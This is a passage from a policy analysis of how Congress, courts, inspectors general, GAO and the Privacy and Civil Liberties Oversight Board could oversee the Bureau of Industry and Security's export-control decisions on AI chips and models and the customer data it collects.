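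Congress could reduce the risk by having the judges rule on specific requests. For example, it could require a court order, like the one for tax returns, before police can see BIS's customer files. An investigator would have to name the customer and the reason, and approving that request is much closer to issuing a warrant than approving a rulebook is. Congress could instead give the power to a panel outside the judiciary. That would avoid the problem, but the panel would need some other protection from the President.

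### Who would bring the case?

A refused supplier knows it has lost a sale, so it can usually show standing, which requires a concrete injury that BIS caused and a court could remedy. A customer may have standing too, if it finds out about its injury.

One customer has already gone to court. On June 12, 2026, BIS sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Eleven days later Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that BIS had exceeded its powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

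Legion's case for standing looks good, since it lost a service it was paying for, but winning is harder. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, although the restriction covered foreigners from everywhere. That mismatch might defeat the order under ordinary review, but under *Changji* Legion has to identify a clear prohibition that BIS violated. If BIS withdraws the order, the court will probably dismiss the case as moot.

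Legion knew about the decision because its software stopped working. If BIS only holds a customer's name, the customer notices nothing, and might not be able to sue even after finding out. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that those whose reports had never gone to any business could not sue over the false flag because it had caused them no concrete harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists who feared surveillance under Section 702 lost because they couldn't show that the government would collect their messages.

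Congress could help customers who have lost something. Federal wiretap law generally requires the government to tell people about a wiretap within 90 days of its end, unless a judge postpones the notice. A similar rule could require BIS to tell a customer that the bureau had refused a license because of information about that customer, after a delay long enough to protect an investigation. The start-up could then show its share register to a judge. But a customer whose details BIS had only stored or passed on within the government might still lack standing, because Congress can't give a right to sue to someone the courts consider unharmed.

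A favorable license for a rival raises a different difficulty. Dong lists many possible plaintiffs against the Nvidia deal: Huawei faces new competition in China, cloud providers may lose Chinese customers, American AI companies face stronger Chinese rivals, and American buyers may wait longer for chips. Courts do accept sales lost to a competitor as an injury. California might also sue, on the theory that Nvidia's payments under the deal reduce its taxable income.

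This list is convincing in theory, but the companies on it have reasons not to sue. American buyers depend on Nvidia for chips. Huawei is itself on the Entity List and would have to ask an American court for help. Dong's argument also relies on Trump's public statement that the payment was the price of the license, which ties the rivals' losses to the payment. A President who did a favor without announcing it would leave no such evidence, and because license files are confidential, rivals might never learn of the sale.

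If an approval's only fault is that it is dangerous, there may be no one who can sue. Courts don't treat a citizen's belief that BIS has made the country less safe as an injury, because everyone else has the same complaint. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), they have also presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to act against a suspected violator, even under the APA. A rival chip buyer that suspected Megaspeed of smuggling could have written to BIS, but a judge would almost certainly have refused to order an investigation.

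## Could inspectors general and congressional auditors do the job?

Auditors can examine a decision even if nobody has sued over it. The Commerce Department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can already read BIS's license files, and both have recently found serious weaknesses there. But they can only recommend changes, and BIS has rejected or stopped answering some of their recommendations. Their recent work has also mostly covered enforcement and efficiency, not what BIS does with customers' information.

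### What the Commerce inspector general can demand

The law gives an inspector general unusual protection from the department's head. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the Commerce inspector general can see any department record unless another statute expressly limits an inspector general's access. ECRA's confidentiality rule contains no such limit, so the inspector general's auditors can read a license application, the customer list attached to it and the emails about it. They can also subpoena documents from companies such as Nvidia, but they can't force private witnesses to testify.

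The Secretary of Commerce has no authority to stop an audit, though the heads of a few departments, including Defense and the Treasury, sometimes can for reasons such as national security. The inspector general must publish reports, leaving out anything secret, and tell Congress twice a year which recommendations the department has not carried out. If a problem is especially serious, the inspector general can write to the Secretary, who has to pass the letter to Congress within seven days.

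The inspector general cannot refuse a license, cancel a reporting rule or make BIS delete a customer's name. The Inspector General Act also forbids department heads to give inspectors general responsibility for running programs, because they would then be auditing their own work. If Congress wanted the inspector general to approve BIS's demands for customer data in advance, it would have to grant that power and also change this rule.

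### Checks that BIS left open

BIS sometimes sends an officer to a foreign buyer after delivery to see whether the goods are there and the buyer is using them as promised. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined how well BIS kept track of these visits in China and Hong Kong. The auditors reviewed all 642 checks that BIS approved there in the five years to September 2024.

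Auditors found 99 checks still open in BIS's case system. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million. In most of the other 76 cases, an officer had visited but staff had not sent the result to a supervisor within the deadline of five or ten days. Half of those files had been open for more than a year. Thirteen checks had gone badly, but because of the delays, BIS had not flagged the Chinese companies on the watch list it uses to screen later license applications.

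BIS's managers learned about the backlog from the auditors, because their case system can't alert anyone when a check is overdue. BIS accepted both recommendations, to monitor the checks and to report on them regularly to the head of enforcement. It objected to the overall finding that its enforcement was inadequate, saying the auditors had looked at only one part of it. That objection is reasonable, since an open file doesn't prove smuggling. The public can't judge how much the lapses mattered, because the published version of the audit omits what the 23 shipments contained.

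A month earlier, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) covered similar checks on goods that might reach Russia or Belarus. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who choose which shipments to check. They also reviewed 157 of the 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, including every one with a bad or inconclusive result. In 111 of the 157 cases, the case system lacked shipping records or other evidence. In 94 cases, BIS could not verify the buyer, and its staff should have put the buyer on the watch list within days, but they took as long as 706 days and left 15 buyers off the list.

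BIS accepted four of the six recommendations. It refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would push officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets targets for these checks in its annual performance plan, which seems a good answer. BIS responded more convincingly to the complaint that it checks less than 1 percent of exports, noting that most American exports, such as farm goods, are harmless or outside its control.

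The auditors had reported many of the same problems in 2020. BIS agreed then to write proper procedures, but the guides it produced mainly explained how to enter data. The Russia audit was also slow. It began in November 2023 and came out in May 2026. At that pace, an audit begun when the November 2026 rule took effect would come out in May 2029.

### What GAO found about licensing

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) is more directly about license decisions. GAO analyzed BIS's budgets and workload since 2013 and interviewed officials at BIS and the three departments that review applications. BIS had grown from 403 funded positions to 585, but its licensing side had gained only one, while the number of applications it processed each year rose by 53 percent, to about 38,000. BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan for the whole bureau since 2016.

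The interviews also suggest that the other departments' review of licenses is weaker in practice than on paper. BIS writes reports on how risky foreign buyers are and keeps them on a classified website that only a few reviewers can open. Energy Department officials said they didn't always know a report existed. Some reviewers had recommended refusing a license just to start a formal dispute, because BIS shares more information once a dispute begins.

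Defense officials said BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing this in five cases and said the conditions either repeated the exporter's own promises or didn't apply to the sale. BIS may have been right about the conditions, but the Defense officials found out about the removals only because they happened to look up old licenses as precedents.

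Commerce agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, including one that BIS consult the other departments before changing their conditions. In December 2025, Commerce told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO still lists all four as open.

Companies have had no more success through this route. MeriTalk reported that in an earlier GAO review of the chip rules, some industry representatives suggested that Commerce go back to proposing rules before adopting them. BIS adopted both of its main chip rules in 2026 without proposing them first.

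### A legal opinion on the AI Diffusion Rule

GAO also advises Congress on whether agencies have followed certain laws. One is the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect and gives Congress a fast procedure for overturning it. In May 2026 GAO considered a press release from a year earlier, in which BIS had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had not sent the press release to Congress.

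Commerce argued that the announcement was only a first step toward repeal and merely told the public how BIS would use its discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) accepts that the planned repeal was not yet final. But it concludes that the announcement's order to ignore the existing rule was itself a rule, because it suspended licensing duties for everyone at once, and that Commerce should therefore have submitted it.

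The law firm Pillsbury (2026) pointed out that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, so companies that ignored it were relying on BIS's word. GAO could not make BIS enforce or repeal the rule, and the Congressional Review Act generally bars courts from enforcing the Act's own requirements. Still, GAO had examined the legality of a BIS action and published its reasons, which a court would have had trouble doing under *Changji*.

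### What the auditors did not ask

The recent work that comes closest to protecting customers is a test of BIS's computer security. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) assessed whether BIS could detect and respond to intruders. According to FedScoop's *Watchdog*, the auditors caused simulated havoc and made 13 recommendations. Better security could help keep hackers from stealing the Shenzhen developer's details, but it wouldn't settle whether BIS needed those details or which officials may read them.

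| Work | Effectiveness | Legality | Customers' privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general on checks in China (2026) | Yes | Only whether staff followed BIS's rules and guidance | No |
| Inspector general on Russia and Belarus (2026) | Yes | Only whether staff followed BIS's rules and guidance | No |
| Inspector general on cyberattacks (2025) | Yes | Whether BIS met federal security requirements | Only protection from intruders |
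| GAO on licensing (2025) | Yes | No | No |
| GAO on the AI Diffusion Rule (2026) | No | Yes, on one procedural question | No |

Several of the recommendations would spread customers' information further. GAO wants the reviewing departments to have easier access to BIS's reports on buyers, and the inspector general wants BIS to keep more evidence in one place and add names to watch lists promptly. That is sensible advice for catching smugglers, but neither audit recommended a way to remove a company that BIS had listed by mistake. Salehi (2026), a former inspector general, writes in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* that findings like these often lead agencies to tighten enforcement. Honest exporters and their customers may therefore face more questions after a critical audit.

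Auditors also tend to leave policy choices alone. When the inspector general's office reviewed how BIS guards against leaks of chip technology to Chinese nationals working in the United States, it did not dispute the decision to let companies give these workers access without a license. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the auditors instead insisted that BIS had a duty to enforce the ban on passing the technology to China. This restraint would be useful in an overseer of chip licenses.

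### The joint reviews of 2000 to 2007

Congress once required a much broader review. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000, the inspectors general of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State had to examine every year whether export controls were keeping sensitive military technology from countries of concern. They had to consult the heads of the CIA and the FBI and report by March 30. A later amendment also required them to follow up on their earlier recommendations.

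They chose a new subject each year. The first was foreign visitors' access to controlled technology, followed by the lists of controlled goods, the government's computer systems for licensing, enforcement, foreign researchers at universities and companies, and chemical and biological exports. The seventh review was about China, and in the last they checked what had been done about the earlier recommendations.

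The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Interagency Review of Prior Inspector General Recommendations Related to U.S. Export Controls* (2008) covers 49 reports by inspectors general at nine agencies, with 273 recommendations in total. It counts 234 of them, about 86 percent, as closed by the end of 2006, but according to a note under the figures, some of Commerce's closed recommendations were never carried out. The other 39 had been open for one to seven years. GAO's *Export Controls* (2007) likewise told Congress that agencies had yet to implement many of GAO's recommendations.

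The China review found that the departments coordinated adequately when they disagreed over a license. It also found that BIS needed to improve its checks on buyers in China and Hong Kong and could do more to make exporters obey license conditions (Department of Defense Inspector General, 2007). Nearly twenty years later, the 2026 audit again found problems with these checks, so repeated reviews had not been enough to make BIS fix them for good.

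The format worked better, because the inspectors general put their unclassified findings in a public volume, sensitive material in a restricted one and intelligence in a secret one. Congress could read the whole account, and the public could read most of it. But the China review came out ten months late, and the final report was eighteen months late.

The reviews ended because the law set 2007 as their last year and Congress did not extend it, so no one had to argue that export controls no longer needed watching. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Status of Prior Export Control Recommendations* (2007) describes the same fixed period.

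### What a new joint review would need

Congress could revive the reviews with a paragraph in a defense bill, but the old wording wouldn't cover much of what has changed. It applied to transfers of sensitive technology abroad, not to customer information reported to the government. It also left out the Treasury, which helped write the November 2026 rule. A new law should add the Treasury's inspector general. It should also add the Justice Department's, because the FBI may want BIS's files for other investigations.

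The auditors would need to draw random samples of refused applications and Entity List decisions as well as approvals. In each sampled file that contains customer information, they would check:

- whether a rule, a license condition or a lawful demand allowed BIS to collect it;
- whether it was accurate, and whether BIS relied on it to refuse a license;
- which officials had searched for it or received it, and why;
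- whether BIS still had a reason to keep it.

Congress would first have to set limits on sharing and storing customer records, so that auditors have rules to check against. BIS would also have to log every search of those records, because auditors would otherwise have to rely on officials' memories.

Random sampling is a good way to find common errors. If 3 percent of license files contained a serious mistake, a sample of 100 would include at least one such file about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But BIS processes about 38,000 applications a year, so any particular file would have about a 1 in 380 chance of being picked. The Brazilian start-up with the misreported shareholder would probably still go without its chips unless Congress also gave it a way to file a complaint.

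Congress could require BIS to reconsider, within 30 days, any decision that the auditors found was based on a factual error. BIS would still make the new decision, so the auditors would not be running the program. Congress could also require BIS to explain each rejected recommendation to the two committees that oversee it. That requirement would have made it harder for Commerce to stop replying to GAO after agreeing with it.

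### Who can remove the auditors

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email in one evening. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he did neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, because the President could send the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice requirement therefore doesn't prevent a President from removing an inspector general.

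The Commerce Department's Senate-confirmed inspector general, Peggy Gustafson, had left a year before the dismissals, and the Senate had not confirmed a successor. The law generally requires an acting inspector general to come from an inspector general's office, which makes it harder to install a political aide, but an acting inspector general who hopes for the permanent job still has a reason not to displease the White House.

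The two critical audits of 2026 show that Commerce's auditors kept working after the dismissals. But they mostly examined files from the Biden years, and BIS blamed "the last administration's weaknesses" in its reply to the China audit. An audit of Trump's deal with Nvidia would be a much harder test of their independence.

GAO has stronger protection. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them early. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, deputy director of the White House budget office, to succeed him. GAO reviews that office's spending decisions. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations* (2026) lists Ueland's hearing for November 19, along with hearings for several inspector general nominees.

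Ueland's confirmation is uncertain. A commission of congressional leaders and committee members is supposed to recommend candidates, though the President doesn't have to choose one of them. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, says a Democratic majority would follow a "bipartisan process" (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*). If the Senate doesn't vote before the current Congress ends in early January, the nomination will normally lapse. Government Executive quoted Ueland as promising, "I'm not here as a plant." If the Senate confirms Ueland, the term will last until about 2041, even if that promise turns out to be false.

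GAO's independence from the President also limits what Congress can let it do. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give the comptroller general, who heads GAO, power to carry out the law, because Congress can remove the comptroller general. GAO can therefore tell Congress that BIS has broken the law, but Congress can't authorize GAO to block a license.

### What a recommendation can change

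Auditors get some problems fixed even though they have no binding power. After the China audit, BIS acted on all 13 neglected cases by adding the companies to its watch list, opening investigative leads, or both. During the Russia audit, it added 19 more parties to the list after the auditors asked about them. BIS would probably correct the start-up's ownership record just as readily if an auditor happened to find the mistake, because staff have little reason to defend a clerical error.

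Commerce's response to GAO shows that when a change needs the leadership's support, Congress has to take over from the auditors. Audits at least give Congress findings it can use. A July 2026 letter to BIS about its staffing and enforcement, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), drew on a GAO report about staff cuts. Four days earlier, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had used ECRA to demand documents about gaps in the chip controls.

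Using inspectors general and congressional auditors would cost little compared with the alternatives. The offices exist, their staff have security clearances, and the law already gives them access to the files. Congress would mainly have to pay for more auditors, including some who understand chips and cloud computing. Regular audits of BIS's customer records therefore seem worth having whatever other oversight Congress creates. But an audit that takes two years would come too late to stop BIS from making an improper demand for data.

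Auditors would also struggle to investigate favoritism that involves the White House. The Commerce inspector general could subpoena Nvidia's records about the ballroom donation, but the National Security Council and the President's other staff have no inspector general. In 2002 GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for the names of people who had met with a White House energy policy task force. A federal judge dismissed the case because GAO's head had no standing to bring it, and GAO did not appeal.

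## Could the existing privacy board take this on?

Auditors have not asked whether BIS needs the customer information it collects, or who else in government should see it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) asks such questions about counterterrorism programs, but most of BIS's work has nothing to do with terrorism, and PCLOB can only give advice. Since January 2025, only one of its five seats has been filled. Even if Congress widened its remit, PCLOB could not adopt a finding about BIS until it had at least two more members.

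### What the law lets PCLOB do

The 9/11 Commission recommended a board to protect civil liberties as the government gained new powers. Congress created PCLOB in 2004 but put it inside the White House, whose staff made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned over the changes. In 2007 Congress made PCLOB an independent agency, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). All five members now need Senate confirmation and serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

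PCLOB's statute (42 U.S.C. § 2000ee) gives it two purposes. The board reviews what the executive branch does to protect the country from terrorism and weighs the need for those actions against privacy and civil liberties. It must also make sure that officials consider civil liberties when they develop counterterrorism laws and policies. PCLOB reports to Congress and the President at least twice a year, includes dissenting members' views, and publishes as much as secrecy allows. Agencies don't have to follow its recommendations.

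PCLOB can ask any part of the executive branch for relevant documents, including classified ones, but not for information about covert action. With a wider remit, it could look beyond BIS to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which drafted the November 2026 rule and which the Commerce inspector general cannot audit. The White House might still withhold records by claiming executive privilege.

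Its power over private companies is weaker. To get documents from Nvidia, PCLOB would have to ask the Attorney General for a subpoena. The Attorney General can refuse, but must explain the refusal in writing and notify the House and Senate Judiciary Committees. The Commerce inspector general can issue the subpoena without asking the Attorney General.

### Why most of BIS's work falls outside

The chip rules are mainly about China's military and its AI industry. PCLOB reviews counterterrorism actions, and a BIS decision on whether a supplier may send chips to Malaysia for the developer in Shenzhen is not one. Neither is a foundry's report on a chip designer, nor the 2024 proposal on cloud customers, which was about malicious hacking.

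A few of BIS's activities probably fall within PCLOB's remit. ECRA tells Commerce to put foreign companies on the Entity List for reasons that include terrorism, and some controls on Iran and North Korea exist because the US considers them state sponsors of terrorism. But oversight of BIS's customer files would be oddly divided. If FBI agents searched the files in a terrorism investigation, PCLOB could review the search, though not an identical search in a trade secrets case.

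PCLOB sometimes looks at information that businesses collect. According to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, the board held a public forum on "debanking", in which banks cut off customers, and on other financial tools that the government uses to fight terrorism. Banks' reports on their customers are a good model for the reports cloud providers might one day have to file. PCLOB can study the banks' reports because the government uses them partly to find terrorists' money.

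Another difficulty is that BIS's files are mostly about companies, while people usually think of privacy and civil liberties as belonging to individuals. The Brazilian start-up's complaint about its ownership record concerns accuracy and fair treatment, so PCLOB's members could reasonably say it was outside their responsibilities, even if Congress added export controls to their list of subjects.

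### What Congress would have to change

| | Now | What chip oversight would need |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Counterterrorism | How BIS collects, uses, keeps and shares customer information under ECRA |
| Interests protected | Privacy and civil liberties | Also accuracy, and the confidential business information of companies |
| Government records | Those relevant to its counterterrorism work | An express right to files that ECRA makes confidential |
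| Company records | Subpoenas through the Attorney General | Preferably its own subpoena power |
| Reports | To the President and several committees of Congress | Also to Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, as a matter of course |
| Members | Experts in privacy and civil liberties | At least one who knows export controls or chips |
| Staff | Mainly suited to reviewing counterterrorism programs | Trade lawyers, chip engineers and data specialists |

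The first row matters most, and Congress should keep the new subject narrow. If PCLOB oversaw all of BIS's licensing, privacy experts would have to judge whether H200s help the Chinese army, and weigh catching smugglers against protecting customers. Limiting PCLOB to customer information would avoid most of these judgments, but another body would then have to check for favoritism and poor enforcement.

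Congress could give PCLOB access to the files with a short amendment that adds it to the exception ECRA's confidentiality rule already makes for GAO. BIS could share files case by case without an amendment, but an overseer shouldn't need the agency's permission for each one.

PCLOB could also take a smaller step without an amendment, by adding Commerce to the list of agencies that must have a privacy and civil liberties officer. The U.S. Code's *Privacy and civil liberties officers* requires one at ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the FBI, and lets PCLOB add others. The officer reviews the department's own practices, makes sure it has a way to handle individuals' complaints, and reports to PCLOB. This wouldn't replace an outside check, because the officer would work for the Secretary of Commerce, but it would cost very little.

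The other changes need money. PCLOB's *Financial Reports* show that it had ten full-time employees in September 2018, two of whom handled finance and accounting. It later grew to a few dozen employees and had a budget of about $14 million in fiscal year 2024. BIS, by comparison, has 585 funded positions.

PCLOB would not need to match that, since it could examine samples, as the auditors do. A team of 15 might cost roughly $5 million a year, including secure offices. That is cheap for the government but more than a third of PCLOB's 2024 budget. PCLOB might also want better tools for searching BIS's records. In its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it reported that it used none of the AI that federal policy covers, and that it would reconsider once it had a quorum.

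After the Snowden leaks, Senators Ron Wyden and Tom Udall proposed extending PCLOB's remit from counterterrorism to all foreign intelligence and letting it issue its own subpoenas. Congress never passed their bill. Overseeing chip licensing would be a bigger expansion, because it would take PCLOB outside intelligence altogether.

### Could the President do it by order?

PCLOB already has some work that Congress didn't give it. The 2022 executive order that created the Data Protection Review Court also encouraged PCLOB to review the intelligence agencies' new privacy rules and to check every year how well they handle foreigners' complaints. The European Union relied on these safeguards in 2023 when it approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which companies use to send personal data from Europe to the United States.

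A President could sign a similar order about BIS and direct Commerce to open its files, which would be much faster than legislation. But the next President could revoke the order, and PCLOB may spend its money only on purposes Congress has authorized. A review of chip customers would be much harder to justify than one of signals intelligence, which at least overlaps heavily with counterterrorism. A President also seems unlikely to volunteer for such a review, because the President's own staff helped write the November rule.

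The European arrangement also shows that PCLOB can keep a formal role after losing most of its members. In July 2026 its one remaining member met the EU's justice commissioner to discuss PCLOB's "continuing role". The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, but the court judged the framework as it stood in 2023, when PCLOB still had a quorum.

### What a working board can achieve

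PCLOB's best-known success is its January 2014 report on the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. PCLOB started its review in 2013, after the Snowden leaks. Its members and staff questioned officials and studied classified files.

Three of the five members concluded that the law did not allow the program. The other two disagreed, and also opposed the recommendation to end it. PCLOB also tested whether the program worked by reviewing the cases the government offered as successes. It found none in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

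The report also explained that an analyst could start with a suspect's number, look up everyone it had contacted, then everyone those people had contacted, and then go one step further. If each number had 75 new contacts, the second step would reach 5,625 numbers and the third would reach 421,875.

Six days before the report came out, President Obama, whom PCLOB had already briefed, limited searches to two steps and had the FISC approve search terms. In 2015 Congress ended bulk collection and created a panel of outside advisers for the FISC, as PCLOB had recommended. A federal appeals court also ruled against the program that year, agreeing with PCLOB's reading of the law, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia notes. In 2019 the same appeals court took much of its description of Section 702 from a separate PCLOB report, because so many of that program's procedures were secret.

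PCLOB deserves only part of the credit. Snowden's disclosures had made the program a scandal before PCLOB reviewed it, a separate panel that Obama appointed had also recommended ending it, and companies and civil liberties groups were pushing for change. But PCLOB's review is a good model for reviewing BIS, because the board asked what the government had gained from holding so much data. PCLOB could take a sample of license files and count how often a remote user's name changed BIS's decision. If names almost never changed the decision, Congress would have a strong reason to end their collection.

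The board's advice has had less effect when Congress was reluctant. In September 2023, a three-member majority recommended requiring a judge's approval for the government to search Section 702 data for information about Americans. The following April, a House amendment to require warrants for such searches failed on a 212–212 vote.

### A board with one member

On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, a White House official emailed PCLOB's three Democrats, who had formed the majority in 2023, and told them to resign within two days. None received a reason, and all three lost their positions. When one of them, Travis LeBlanc, asked for a copy of the President's order, the official replied that the email itself "serves as the Presidential action". The fifth seat was already empty, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained.

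PCLOB needs three members for a quorum, which it no longer has. It can still publish staff reports and reports by individual members under a policy it adopted in October 2024, before it lost its quorum. The government's lawyers say it can also continue projects that a full board had opened. A review of BIS would be a new project, so PCLOB probably couldn't begin one now.

Williams's term ended on January 29, 2026, and the law lets a member stay for up to one more year. Unless the Senate confirms her for another term, she has to leave by January 29, 2027, and PCLOB may then have no members.

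PCLOB has also lacked a quorum without anyone being fired. It had none from early 2008 until August 2012, because presidents were slow to nominate members and the Senate was slow to confirm them. It lacked one again for more than 18 months before September 2018. Including the current gap, PCLOB has been without a quorum for about eight of the nineteen years since Congress made it independent. A legal ban on dismissals would therefore solve only part of the problem.

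PCLOB's staff have kept working. A 2026 staff report found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor and had little effect on how the bureau used its resources. That is real criticism of a powerful agency, but it concerns effectiveness rather than civil liberties.

A staff report on Section 702, released on April 2, 2026, caused much more argument. The surveillance law was due to expire 18 days later. The staff found that the program remained highly valuable and that recent reforms were protecting privacy. They also found that the agencies followed the rules on choosing foreign targets more than 99.8 percent of the time, according to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026). But they worried that FBI agents had become too hesitant to search the data for information about Americans.

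Those searches fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, dismissed the document as "a BethCLOB report". Senator Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, told people not to "fall for it". PCLOB replied that its staff were professionals working under rules that the full board had approved. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, said the report made a strong case for renewing the law.

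The critics are right about the process, whatever one thinks of the conclusions. Williams had no colleague who could dissent, and she published an op-ed urging Congress to renew Section 702. In 2014 and 2023, Congress could compare the majority's arguments with the minority's. A one-member board could produce an equally one-sided review of BIS, and readers without access to the files could not tell.

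### *LeBlanc v. PCLOB*

LeBlanc and Edward Felten, another dismissed member, sued in February 2025. Their case went to Judge Reggie Walton, who had also heard Changji Esquel's challenge to the Entity List. On May 21 Walton ruled that the dismissals were unlawful and ordered PCLOB to take both men back. He acknowledged that the statute doesn't expressly limit removal, but he inferred a limit from how Congress had designed the agency. In 2007 Congress had deleted a sentence under which members served "at the pleasure of the President".

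The government appealed, and on July 1 three judges of the D.C. Circuit suspended Walton's order. They concluded in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that the government was likely to win. They acknowledged that PCLOB would have no quorum, but noted that the Supreme Court had allowed other dismissals to stand despite the same objection.

On July 18, the full D.C. Circuit refused to reconsider the suspension, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. On October 1, the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). In 2026, the Supreme Court sided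 with the President and found that he has unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*.

The PCLOB case was still pending in November 2026. On November 13, James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to side with the dismissed members. Four days later, Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, reported that a panel had considered the removal of members from two "obscure government boards". PCLOB is very probably one of them. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

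### Why *Slaughter* doesn't settle it

The FTC's statute lets the President remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress had plainly tried to protect the commissioners, and the dispute was about whether the Constitution allowed that protection. PCLOB's statute has no such words, so the judges must first decide whether Congress protected the board's members at all, and only then whether the Constitution allows it.

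On that first question, the government has the stronger case. The Supreme Court has said that Congress must use very clear language to limit the President's power to remove officials. It has occasionally inferred a limit when a statute was silent, but only for officials who decide cases, such as the members of a commission that ruled on war damage claims. PCLOB does not decide cases. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit refused to infer protection for members of the Administrative Conference, an advisory agency.

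Walton's best point is that Congress deleted the sentence, presumably for a reason. But Congress was rewriting most of the statute at the time and could easily have added a sentence protecting the members from dismissal. Presidents can normally dismiss the officials they appoint without explicit permission in the law, so the deletion may have changed nothing.

PCLOB's lack of power helps its members more on the constitutional question. A President has a strong argument for controlling who runs the FTC because it sues companies and issues rules that bind them, whereas PCLOB can't order anyone to do anything. Before the *Slaughter* decision, one D.C. Circuit judge raised the possibility that Congress could still protect members of purely advisory bodies from removal. The appeals court may never reach that question, because it can rule for the government solely on the ground that the statute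 contains no explicit removal protection.

Winning their case would now help LeBlanc, Felten and PCLOB less than it would have in 2025. Felten could not have served past January 29, 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, so a win could let him rejoin Williams on the board, but two members are one short of a quorum. If Williams then left in January 2027 without a successor, LeBlanc would be the only member.

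## Could Congress create a new body that stays independent?

Congress can create a new body to oversee BIS, but it probably can't both let that body block BIS decisions and protect its members from dismissal by the President. The Supreme Court held in June 2026 that the President may dismiss officials who exercise executive power, and blocking a BIS decision very likely requires that power. A body that only investigates and reports is legally safer, especially if it works for Congress. Overseers in one Treasury program do block searches of private records, but their role comes from an agreement with the European Union.

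### What the Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

PCLOB's members are still in court partly because their statute has no provision on dismissal. Congress could avoid that problem by giving a new body's members for-cause removal protection in the law that creates it, which would forbid the President to dismiss them except for stated reasons. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had such a clause for more than a century.

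In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), in which the Supreme Court upheld the clause limiting the president's power to remove FTC commissioners after President Franklin Roosevelt fired one.

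The Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution's text, which gives "the executive Power" to one President. No President can carry out every law alone, so other officials use that power on the President's behalf. Voters can hold the President responsible for what those officials do, he reasoned, only if the President can remove them. Roberts also relied on a 1789 debate in the first Congress over who could dismiss the heads of the new departments. That Congress concluded that the Constitution gave the power to the President.

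Roberts called three of the FTC's powers executive. The agency makes rules with the force of law, investigates businesses and rules on violations in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court. BIS does similar things, but nobody doubts that it answers to the President. The question is whether a body overseeing BIS would need powers like these.

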